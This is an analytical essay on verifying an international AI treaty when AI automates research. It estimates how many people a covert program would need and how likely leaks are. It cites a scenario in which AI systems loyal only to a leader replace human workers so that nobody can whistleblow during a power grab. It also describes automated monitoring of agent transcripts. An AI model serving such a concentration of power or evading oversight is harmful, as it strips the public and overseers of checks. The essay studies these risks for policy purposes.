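Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced the first version of an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but it did not reach AL5 in any area.

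OpenAI made a similar claim the same month in *Research acceleration*, saying that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028.

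Both companies graded themselves. Anthropic used AI to help with the grading and acknowledges the risk in this, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Neither company claims that it could do without most of its staff. If AI did 26% of the work at a developer with 3,000 researchers, without supervision, and the rest took as many people as before, the developer would still need 2,220 researchers. It would need only 30 if AI did 99% of the work (own arithmetic).

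That calculation is too pessimistic about automation in one respect, because AI also speeds up the work that people still lead. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that this was mostly due to AI. But AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training.

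Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model gave a much larger figure, reporting that they were on average 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If that were literally true, 250 people could do the work of 3,000. But the company's overall progress only doubled, and METR considers such self-reports hard to interpret. The gap may exist partly because the model was new, and probably also because research needs computing power and good ideas, which faster coding does not supply.

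Anthropic showed METR its headcount and which staff members it credits with progress, according to thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length. These data would bear directly on how many people the research needs, but Anthropic redacted even the detailed description of them.

The number of agents that one person can supervise also limits how small a research core can be. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents ran at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, or about six per employee. If 30 people ran 30,000 agents, each would be responsible for 1,000 (own arithmetic). Software already does most of the monitoring. Each week it flagged about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to humans. A handful of people could read 50 transcripts a week,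 but they would have to trust the software to pick the right ones.

### Why some writers expect a few dozen

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expects that very few people will know about the most advanced AI systems. His argument is about AI companies and does not involve a treaty. He guesses that companies typically announce a new frontier capability three to nine months after it exists. He expects their leaders to want a longer delay for AGI, because they would fear competitors, a public backlash and being shut down. He defines AGI as AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task, and it would let companies continue the research with fewer people than earlier secret projects like Google's Dragonfly (a censored search engine for China) needed. He predicts that only a few dozen people would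 be responsible for finding out whether the latest systems can be trusted.

Kokotajlo's few dozen is closer to a count of the core researchers than of everyone who could leak, because he also expects a few research teams, the company's leaders, its security staff and selected White House officials to know. He thinks the leaders would tell the president on purpose, since a president who already knew about the project would regard a whistleblower as a traitor.

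He expects the Chinese government to discover such a secret anyway, much as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while Congress did not. He also admits that some kinds of training may be hard to hide, such as a method that learns from millions of customer conversations.

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order or talk. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, considers what would happen if AI systems loyal only to the leader could replace these people. The leader could then develop weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow". This scenario includes robots that do manual labor, so machines would replace much of the support ring as well as the researchers.

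Forethought acknowledges that a program with no potential whistleblowers would require AI far more capable than today's, with systems that surpass the best human experts in every field that matters for taking power. It also expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law as well as their leaders' instructions, especially in governments and armies. A state that wanted such a program would need people to overcome that pressure.

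According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a less extreme future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. At the lower ratio, 30 people would do the work of 3,000. But the same article reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole job can go. If people must still do a tenth of the work, automating the rest cannot make the whole more than ten times as fast.

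### Doubts about full automation

Experts disagree about whether this bottleneck will go away. *When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Some observers believed that fully automated AI research was on its way, while others saw the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. There was no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or plateau. If it plateaus, a covert program would still need hundreds or thousands of researchers, and the verifier's problem would be much closer to the historical ones.

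CSET also warns that new data may not settle the matter, because people with different views make different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, someone who thinks research is mostly engineering could read the rise in Anthropic's index as a sign that most of the work will soon be automated, while someone who thinks judgment is the scarce ingredient could reply that AI has taken over the easiest quarter.

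The evidence since the workshop favors those who expected acceleration. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it may have missed some. The post by thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which AI research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of 2027. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a short, self-graded data series. Still, a treaty would have to last many years, so a verifier would take a large risk by assuming that the research will always need thousands of people.

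A covert program might also not need full automation. If everyone else had stopped, 30 people could advance the frontier at a small fraction of today's pace and still be ahead. A few dozen people is therefore a less far-fetched figure for a slow program than for one trying to match Anthropic's or OpenAI's current pace.

### The support ring

Even if AI wrote the code and designed the experiments, a covert program would still need people to pay for, build, supply and guard its data center, and some of them would have to know what it was for. The table lists these people by function. The numbers are guesses, chosen to give a round total of 300.

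| Function | People who would learn that the program is forbidden | People who might see only ordinary work | Informed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political approval | Leaders who order it, close aides, officials who answer the verifier's questions | Staff who handle routine paperwork | 40 |
| Finance | Officials who know what the money buys | Accountants who process payments | 20 |
| Chip supply | Officials who know where the chips are going | Sellers and shippers | 40 |
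| Construction | Senior site managers | Builders and electricians | 30 |
| Power | A few planners at the utility or ministry | Other utility staff | 10 |
| Data-center operation | Engineers who run the training jobs | Technicians who replace broken hardware | 80 |
| Security | Officers who vet staff and investigate leaks | Guards at the gate | 80 |

An estimated 2 to 4% of the Manhattan Project's workforce was informed. As a rough check, 300 informed people at that share would imply a total workforce of 7,500 to 15,000 (own arithmetic). That is plausible for a very large data center and its suppliers, but much too high for a small one. The number of informed politicians could be small, as it was in the Manhattan Project.

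Security could add more people than the table allows for. Watching 330 people for signs of disloyalty takes staff, and if they know what they are protecting, they become part of the informed group. Kokotajlo mentions a pressure to keep the group small, which is that a government would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might leak.

How many of the others learn the secret depends partly on what the treaty forbids. If it bans only certain research, a technician in a hidden data center may see only ordinary servers and have no reason for suspicion. The agreement that Scher uses as his model would also have states locate and monitor every AI cluster of more than trivial size. An undeclared cluster would then violate the treaty, and a technician who knows the rule and notices that no inspector ever visits would know enough to expose the program. The same workforce could then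 include thousands of informed people instead of 300, and even a builder who suspects nothing can tell the verifier where the data center is.

The table also leaves out the people who would use the system. A state that develops a powerful AI in secret presumably wants something from it, such as better weapons or better intelligence. Kokotajlo imagines requests from the military, lawyers fighting lawsuits, and security staff who want to find leakers. The state might not tell some users where the system came from, but its abilities would be hard to explain if everyone believed AI development had stopped.

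### Small experiments and large training runs

The number of people needed to support the program depends mostly on how much computing power it needs, and much research needs surprisingly little. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. All 36 concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. For each innovation, the paper estimates how much computation the original experiments used and the capacity of the hardware they ran on.

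About half of the innovations would still have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips. The researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, worked on a single machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100 (own arithmetic from Barnett's figures). By contrast, the experiments behind ZeRO, a method of spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, though they took very little computation in total.

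Eight H100s fit in one server. A state could install one without a construction project, power station or special budget, so hardly anyone outside the core research team would have to know about it. Scher calls such clusters effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find all of them. Research at this scale would also leave a verifier without most of the physical evidence that could otherwise make up for the lack of informants.

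Barnett's figures understate the computing power needed to develop the innovations. They leave out failed experiments, and often the later work showing that an idea held up in larger models. They also omit the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and everything after pretraining. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would use them more carefully. Hardware capacity used for innovations roughly doubled each year, and if this continued, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. That is still only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

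Automation increases the need for chips, because each AI agent that replaces a human researcher has to run on them. Scher thinks that running existing models takes relatively few chips, but 30,000 agents at once would need far more than one server. An automated program would therefore replace some of its researchers with hardware that other people have to buy, install and power. How many people that takes depends on how efficiently the models run, which a verifier would find hard to observe.

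A covert program that trained a frontier model would again need most of the people in the support ring. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that several of the most important innovations have different benefits at different scales. Researchers therefore have to test an idea on a much larger cluster to learn whether it will improve a frontier model. The 100,000-H100 facility from *How to Catch a GPU* would draw about 70 megawatts for its chips alone, at 700 watts per chip (own arithmetic). Planners, builders, utility staff and suppliers would all have to deal with it, and some of them would ask what it was for.

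The number of people who know about a covert program might therefore stay close to the size of the core research team while the program runs small experiments, then grow when the state decides to train a large model. A verifier would have the fewest potential informants early on, when a warning would be most useful.

### Why 30, 330 and 3,000

The reference program of 30 people is one reading of "a few dozen". It matches Kokotajlo's description of the people overseeing a secret AGI project, and is what remains of 3,000 if automation reaches the lower ratio in Anthropic's scenario. No existing developer has shown that such a program is achievable. The figure assumes AI somewhat better than today's and a program that either stays small or hides its purpose from almost everyone who supports it.

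Adding the 300 people in the table gives 330. This is probably the most realistic size for an automated program that trains large models, and it is close to the "few hundred" people who built South Africa's nuclear weapons. The true number could easily be half or triple that, depending on the treaty's rules, the size of the data center and how many people the state's security service insists on involving.

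The largest program, with 3,000 people, falls between the size of Gemini's team and that of Anthropic's whole staff, many of whom would not be needed in a covert program. Its support ring would add about 300 people, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the 3,000 estimate. Compartmentalization could keep some researchers from learning that their work broke a treaty, so 3,000 may overstate how many would know. It would be harder to hide this from the people who combined their results.

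## How much harder detection becomes, and what could offset it

Over three years, the reference programs total 90, 990 and 9,000 person-years. The simpler version of Grimes's formula, 1 − exp(−pNt), gives each program's chance of a leak from its person-years (Nt) and a leak rate (p). Nobody has a rate from a covert AI program, so the table uses rates from older cases. Its percentages (own arithmetic) illustrate the effect of size but don't predict what a real program would do.

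| Leak rate per person per year | Case with a similar rate | 30 people | 330 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | PRISM, counting the whole NSA | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| 2.5 in 10,000 | FBI forensics | 2.2% | 22% | 89% |
| 8.3 in 10,000 | Soviet spies at Los Alamos | 7.2% | 56% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | South Africa's bomb | 8.6% | 63% | above 99.9% |

How much automation hurts a verifier depends on the leak rate. At the PRISM rate, cutting a program from 3,000 people to 30 makes a leak a hundred times less likely, but the verifier loses little, because even the larger program would have stayed secret 96% of the time. At 2.5 in 10,000 (the middle rate), the same cut takes the verifier from probably hearing about the program to almost certainly not hearing about it.

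A program of 3,000 people has an even chance of leaking within three years if the leak rate is 77 in a million per person per year. The rate would have to be 700 in a million for a program of 330 and 7,700 in a million for a program of 30. The Los Alamos rate is high enough for the two larger programs but is about a ninth of the rate required for the smallest. Only the earlier estimates for corporate fraud and cartels come near 7,700 in a million, and they include discoveries that involved no insider.

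Shared loyalty would change these percentages more than the bystander effect would. In the earlier example of shared loyalty, half of all programs never leak and the rest leak at twice the average rate. At the middle rate, this would lower the chance of a leak from 89% to 49% for 3,000 people but leave it at 2.2% for 30, so automation would reduce the chance by about half as much as the table implies. If the bystander effect made people on a staff of 3,000 less likely to speak, so that people in a team of 30 were 50% more likely to do so, the 2.2% would become 3.3%.

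How the state selects its staff could matter more. In the earlier invented example, members of the research core leaked at a third of the average rate when the state had excluded every high-risk person, and at seven times the average when three of the 30 were high-risk. Applied to the middle rate, those factors give 0.7% and 15%. The contrast between Soviet and German intelligence at Los Alamos suggests that the verifier's effort may matter most.

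### What silence is worth

A verifier that has heard nothing for three years can use Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much its suspicion should fall. The calculation is simplest with odds. A 20% suspicion that the other side runs a covert program means odds of 1 to 4. The verifier multiplies those odds by exp(−pNt), the chance that a real program of the suspected size would have stayed silent.

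At the middle rate that chance is 0.105 for a program of 3,000, so the odds fall to about 1 to 38 and the suspicion to 2.6%. The suspicion falls to 16% for a program of 330 and only to 19.6% for a program of 30, a smaller drop than at the Los Alamos rate. The verifier would need 300 years of silence from 30 people to learn as much as it learns from three years of silence from 3,000.

The verifier usually won't know what size of program to look for, so it can easily misread an absence of leaks. Suppose it starts with a 20% suspicion that a secret program exists, split evenly between a program of 3,000 people and one of 30. After three years without a leak, its total suspicion falls to 12%, but nine-tenths of that concerns the small program, which leaks are unlikely to reveal (own arithmetic).

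A tip is also weaker evidence when the suspected program is small, since false tips can arrive whether or not a program exists. Suppose there is a 5% chance that at least one plausible but false tip arrives within three years. If the suspected program has 3,000 people, a tip raises the probability that it exists from 20% to 82%. If it has 30, a tip raises the probability only to 26%, because the tip is more likely to be false than to come from one of the 30.

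The number of false tips may well grow. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, warns in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that informants can already use language models to invent plausible intelligence. Few people used to have the skill to keep up a false persona through repeated meetings and vetting, but AI makes this easier. It can also produce the fake documents and photographs that once required an intelligence agency's help. A verifier that offers large rewards for reports of secret data centers should expect many fabricators.

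Sorting tips takes staff even without AI-generated ones. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*. That ratio, about 530 tips per award recipient, exaggerates the share of useless tips, because awards can come years after a tip and a useful tip may earn nothing. Critics say that only 30 to 50 employees sort the tips, which would mean 500 to 830 per employee each year.

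### Chips, power and satellites

A verifier can also look for the program's hardware by tracking chips, power use and construction. Suppose these physical methods together have a 50% chance of finding a program within three years, whatever its headcount, and that they succeed or fail independently of leaks. The program stays hidden only if neither leaks nor physical methods reveal it. The table uses the middle leak rate (own arithmetic).

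| | 30 people | 330 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak | 2.2% | 22% | 89% |
| Chance of detection by either channel | 51% | 61% | 95% |
| Suspicion after three years with no leak, from 20% | 19.6% | 16% | 2.6% |
| Suspicion after three years with nothing from either channel, from 20% | 11% | 9% | 1.3% |

For the program of 30, nearly all of the 51% chance of detection comes from physical methods. Leaks alone would give the verifier an 89% chance of finding a program of 3,000 people. To have the same chance of finding the program of 30, the verifier would need physical methods that succeed 89% of the time.

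The 50% figure might be about right for a hidden facility with 100,000 chips, but it is far too high for a program that runs small experiments on a single server. Few people outside the research core would know about such a program, so both channels would be weak. At the middle rate, the verifier's chance of detecting it would again be about 2%.

Detection becomes easier when the program tries to use what it has learned. Large training runs take so much computing power that Scher expects a violator with a small hidden cluster to be tempted to use the much larger clusters that the agreement already monitors. Inspectors could require the operators of those clusters to submit their training code, and automated tools could check it for methods that nobody had published or declared. This would work however few people knew about the research. It wouldn't stop a state that trained the model in a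 large hidden data center, but that state would need the support ring, and its program would have about 330 informed people.

The two channels are probably not independent, because a state that guards its people carefully is likely to hide its buildings carefully too. Suppose half of states are careful, and each channel finds 10% of the programs run by careful states and 90% of those run by careless ones, or 50% on average. Together the channels would find 59% of all programs, compared with 75% if they were independent. They would find only 19% of the careful states' programs, which are presumably the ones a verifier worries about most.

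The channels can also help each other. American analysts had satellite images of Sverdlovsk for months before emigrants' stories gave them a reason to look closely. A tip too vague to prove anything may still help a verifier decide where to point a satellite, and finding a suspicious building can help them decide which of several hundred tips to follow up.

Baker and colleagues rely on this kind of redundancy. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, and the three personnel-based methods. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and they combine several so that the failure of one doesn't matter much.

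But automation would weaken all three personnel-based layers, since they all depend on how many people know. If each of the six layers had a 40% chance of detecting a violation, together they would detect it 95% of the time, while the three technical layers alone would detect it 78% of the time (own arithmetic). The technical layers also need much more research, so an agreement signed soon would depend on the layers that automation weakens. Baker and colleagues designed their proposal for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, not for small experiments.

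### How far the leak rate would have to rise

Automation lowers N, and a verifier could try to compensate by raising p. With 30 people instead of 3,000, p would have to be 100 times as high to restore the old chance of a leak. The table shows the effect of smaller increases from the middle rate (own arithmetic).

| Increase in the leak rate | 30 people | 330 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
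| None | 2.2% | 22% | 89% |
| 3 times | 6.5% | 52% | 99.9% |
| 10 times | 20% | 92% | above 99.9% |
| 100 times | 89% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

With a hundredfold increase, one member in 40 would leak each year. That is 30 times the rate at Los Alamos, where a foreign service had sympathizers among the staff. The largest change over time in the earlier cases was a roughly tenfold rise in defections from the Soviet biological weapons program as the Soviet state weakened and collapsed. The rate of known spying by Americans with clearances slightly more than tripled in the 1980s.

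A verifier can't count on the other side's government collapsing, so a tenfold increase looks like an optimistic upper limit. It would restore the old odds of exposing a program of 330 people but leave a program of 30 with an 80% chance of staying secret. Whistleblower programs therefore seem much more promising for reaching the support ring than the research core.

### Rewards, protection and asylum

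Scher proposes secure channels, including anonymous ones, for reporting secret AI projects, with financial rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He models the rewards on the SEC's program, which gives a whistleblower 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Some evidence suggests that rewards work. Eight of the 30 whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* had a financial motive, although only four reported through a process that could have paid them. The paper also cites a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing, though results conflicted on whether money weakens moral motives. Neither finding shows how large the effect would be for state secrets. In Kopányi-Peuker's laboratory game, reducing the cost of volunteering from €8 to €5 raised the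 share of volunteers in groups of three by about half. A very large reward could conceivably have a two- or threefold effect, but this is a guess.

The SEC pays whistleblowers out of penalties, but under a treaty between rivals, a verifier is unlikely to collect a fine from the other state. The verifying states would have to promise the money in advance. The reward would also have to be large. In an economic model that the paper cites, the best reward rises with what the violator stands to gain and the whistleblower stands to lose, and both could be enormous here. Sam Altman has claimed that Meta offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A reward too small to interest a researcher with such offers could still change the life of an official who approves chip purchases.

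The SEC's model fits better when the violator is a company, because its government can fine it, share the fine with the whistleblower and punish anyone who retaliates.

Fear clearly deters some people. Although all 30 whistleblowers spoke out, at least 43% had to overcome a fear of retaliation, at least 47% feared the social consequences, and at least 40% doubted that anybody would act on the report. At least four received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies. People who stayed silent may have had the same fears more strongly. If so, better protection could lead to many more tips than these cases suggest, but nobody has collected data on the people who stayed silent.

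Anonymity would help a member of the research core less than it helps most whistleblowers. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers studied sought it, and two of them later lost it. The paper attributes the low number partly to drawing its sample from lists of famous cases. More than half of the cases involved organizations with over 10,000 employees, and the median was about 38,000. A leaker in a company of that size is hard to find. In a research core of 30, the security service starts with 30 suspects, and the details in the tip may rule out most of them. A technician or purchasing official in the support ring has somewhat more cover.

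Asylum is the one protection that doesn't depend on the violating state. Pasechnik relied on it when he defected in Paris. The paper suggests that the United States could grant foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which it gives to people who help investigators. Offers like these matter most to someone who already wants to talk but fears for a spouse or children. They do little for someone who can't leave the country, and a state can keep 30 people from traveling much more easily than 3,000.

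Half of the 30 whistleblowers first complained inside their own organization, although at least 83% eventually went outside it. In a covert program, the person who hears an internal complaint may be running the violation, and the complainer may not be able to report it again. Scher recommends that verifiers teach researchers the rules and the reporting channels. If researchers learned this before any program went into hiding, some who would have gone to a superior might go straight to the verifier. Since only half of the cases began internally, this would at most double the rate of useful tips.

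The cases also give some reason to doubt that the leak rate is constant. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and its end is known, it typically lasted about three years, so more of them would have waited longer if they had been equally likely to speak at any time. Perhaps most people decide early whether to keep a secret. If so, a stable team of 30 would become less likely to leak over time, and the risk would rise again whenever somebody new joined. A verifier would then learn even less from a second or third year of silence. I wouldn't put much weight on this pattern, because the evidence comes from 30 people who all spoke.

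Everyone in the research core of a covert program would have taken part in the wrongdoing, whereas at most a third of the 30 whistleblowers had. Core members might expect punishment from both sides. A treaty could offer them immunity for reporting the program, as leniency programs do for cartel members.

If rewards and asylum tripled the leak rate and better-known channels doubled it again, the chance of a leak would rise from 2.2% to 13% for a program of 30 people and from 22% to 77% for one of 330 (own arithmetic). Both multipliers are guesses, and they may be too high for people whom a state has chosen for their loyalty.

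### Interviews

Interviews don't depend on anyone coming forward. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at a facility, and Scher suggests interviewing researchers who have the skills for forbidden work.

Suppose there are 30,000 such researchers, in line with Scher's estimate, and inspectors interview 3,000 at random each year. Over three years, they would interview members of a 30-person core about nine times. If each interview had a 5% chance of exposing the program, the chance that at least one did would be 37%, far higher than the chance of a voluntary leak at the middle rate. With a 1% chance per interview, it would be 9% (own arithmetic). The number of interviews with informed people also falls as N shrinks, but inspectors can make up for this by interviewing more researchers, whereas they have no similar way to make up for fewer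 voluntary leaks.

The main doubt about interviews is whether they can expose someone who has prepared for them. The CIA and the NSA require every employee to take a polygraph test, although scientists haven't established that these tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look. *Espionage in Our AI Future* cites an AI model that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory by analyzing faces, eyes and head movements, but Mulligan expects it to do worse in the field.

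If inspectors interviewed all 30,000 researchers with a method that was right 98% of the time, they would flag about 29 of the 30 core members and 600 innocent people. An intelligence service could investigate all 629. At 70% accuracy, they would flag 21 core members and about 9,000 innocent people, which is hardly better than choosing names at random (own arithmetic). Baker and colleagues add that states could abuse better lie detectors, and a government could use one to find dissidents.

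These figures also assume that the program's core staff are on the list of people to interview. Once AI can do most of the research, the people directing it may not need to be recognized experts, and inspectors might never think of interviewing them. Interviews also require the home state's cooperation. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview, to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. If that government is hiding the program, its representative could hear everything the researcher said.

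### Human sources and AI surveillance

Intelligence services can recruit sources instead of waiting for volunteers. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan argues that AI will make human sources more important, mainly because it will make other intelligence less distinctive or less trustworthy. Many countries will be able to afford good satellite imagery and automated analysis, so more of a country's advantage will come from well-placed agents. Disinformation will make intercepted communications harder to use. He imagines a state that hides its real phone calls among ten times as many deepfaked ones, and an agent who can identify the real calls. AI may also make electronic messages insecure or easy to fake, which would make it safer to meet in person.

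Mulligan's argument is about the value of one more source. He accepts that the total value of human intelligence falls, other things being equal, if fewer people have access to secrets. In an extreme case, such as a covert program of 30 people, a source could tell the verifier things that no satellite could show, such as what the research is for and how far it has got, but there would be only 30 people to recruit. His argument is a good reason for a verifier to spend more on trying to recruit each of them, but not a reason to expect success.

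Mulligan also suggests some inexpensive improvements. Case officers, who recruit and run agents, often know too little about AI to recognize valuable information, so he wants all of them to have basic training. A leak that nobody understands doesn't help a verifier, so training would raise the rate of useful leaks even if nobody became more willing to leak. Mulligan also thinks many potential sources have mixed feelings about their AI work, and that some care more about existential risk than about which country wins. He would tell them that only the United States can develop AI safely. A verifier could simply ask them to help enforce an agreement that their own government signed. I find this more persuasive than a request to help a rival, but nobody has tried it.

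AI surveillance works against all of this. Mulligan writes that AI could give counterintelligence officers the "comprehensive, stifling surveillance" they dream of. Security services have long collected more camera footage and recordings than their staff could examine, and AI can search them automatically for signs of a secret meeting. Mulligan is writing about intelligence officers and their agents on foreign streets, but the same methods could be used on the staff of a covert program.

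He also sees a limit. A security service can't investigate everyone who drops a paper cup, even though one cup might contain a message, but it can investigate every cup dropped by a known intelligence officer. By the same reasoning, surveillance could reduce the leak rate most in programs where N is already small. If surveillance cut the middle rate tenfold, the chance of a leak over three years would be 0.2% for 30 people and 2.4% for 330 (own arithmetic). A threefold increase in the rate from rewards would reverse only part of that cut.

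How the two effects balance is unclear. The constant threat of surveillance may also make people resentful, and at least a third of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have had a grudge.

### How much uncertainty to accept

Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering first against covert projects, though he expects automation to weaken both. These views are consistent because his ranking only compares them with the alternatives, so whistleblowers could remain the best tool available even if they failed most of the time. Monitoring devices help only with chips that the verifier has found, and inspectors need some idea of where to go, whereas whistleblowers can report a site that nobody suspected.

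Part of Scher's answer to automation is to prevent it. An agreement could forbid the development of AI systems that are good enough at research to replace human experts, and restrict the spread of any that already exist. A violator would then still need many people, and leaks would work roughly as they have in the past. Scher mentions possible rules, such as capping computer code at 5% of training data, but concedes that nobody can currently prove that a model lacks a capability. He also doubts that companies could keep a determined state from stealing a capable model. AI already does a large share of the research at the leading companies, so this approach becomes less useful with every month that passes before an agreement.

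Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They found a plausible solution to every implementation problem they identified, and think states could eventually be confident that others were keeping an agreement on large-scale AI. Much of the difference comes from what each side wants to verify. Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of chips, which leave strong physical evidence. Scher focuses on research, which can be done on very few chips, and he remains uncertain how easy it would be to verify limits on it.

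States would still have to decide how much risk of undetected cheating to accept. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) draws on experience in nuclear policy to argue that the main obstacles to robust verification have been political, and that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of *significant* quantities of nuclear material in time, rather than every missing gram. An AI agreement would need its own threshold for a significant violation, and a team of 30 with one server might fall below it.

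The negotiations over a nuclear test ban show how hard it is to agree on such a standard. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgments about how much of that uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

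Daley warns that opponents of an AI agreement can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. They could use a hidden program of 30 people this way, because nobody can rule one out. Daley's own example is an agreement to declare large training runs, and he doesn't discuss how many people would know about a secret run. But his standard also applies to a small hidden program. "We will not prove the negative," he writes, and he wants verifiers to detect *consequential* cheating early enough to respond. Evidence that arrives after a state has trained and copied a model comes too late to serve as a warning.

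By that standard, the timing of a leak matters as much as its probability. At the Los Alamos rate, a program of 330 people has a 56% chance of leaking within three years but only a 24% chance within the first year (own arithmetic), and less if the support ring joins later.

One way to judge whether a given chance of detection is high enough is to ask whether it would deter a state from cheating. If a state gains G when its program stays hidden and loses C when somebody detects it, and the chance of detection is d, cheating benefits the state on average only if G is greater than C × d/(1 − d). The leak and physical channels together detected 95% of programs of 3,000 people, so the gain would have to be about 18 times the loss. For programs of 30 people, the figure was 51%, so a gain slightly larger than the loss would be enough (own arithmetic).

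A state that expected AI to bring a lasting and decisive advantage might value the gain so highly that neither figure would deter it. Daley thinks his bargain is plausible only if no side expects a small lead to become permanent. If states expect a lead to fade, a 51% chance of detection might be enough to deter them. The threat of detection could also deter them more than the arithmetic suggests, because the leaders of a covert program don't know their own leak rate either.

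The remedies also create political problems. Daley argues that more intrusive monitoring makes states fear espionage, so they restrict access, and the resulting uncertainty leads the other side to demand more access. Personnel-based verification is especially prone to this problem. Interviews with a rival's best AI researchers could let inspectors learn commercial and military secrets and identify people worth recruiting, and a standing offer of money and asylum is hard to distinguish from ordinary espionage. Even a state that was keeping the agreement would have good reasons to refuse such measures, so the verifier could infer little from a refusal.
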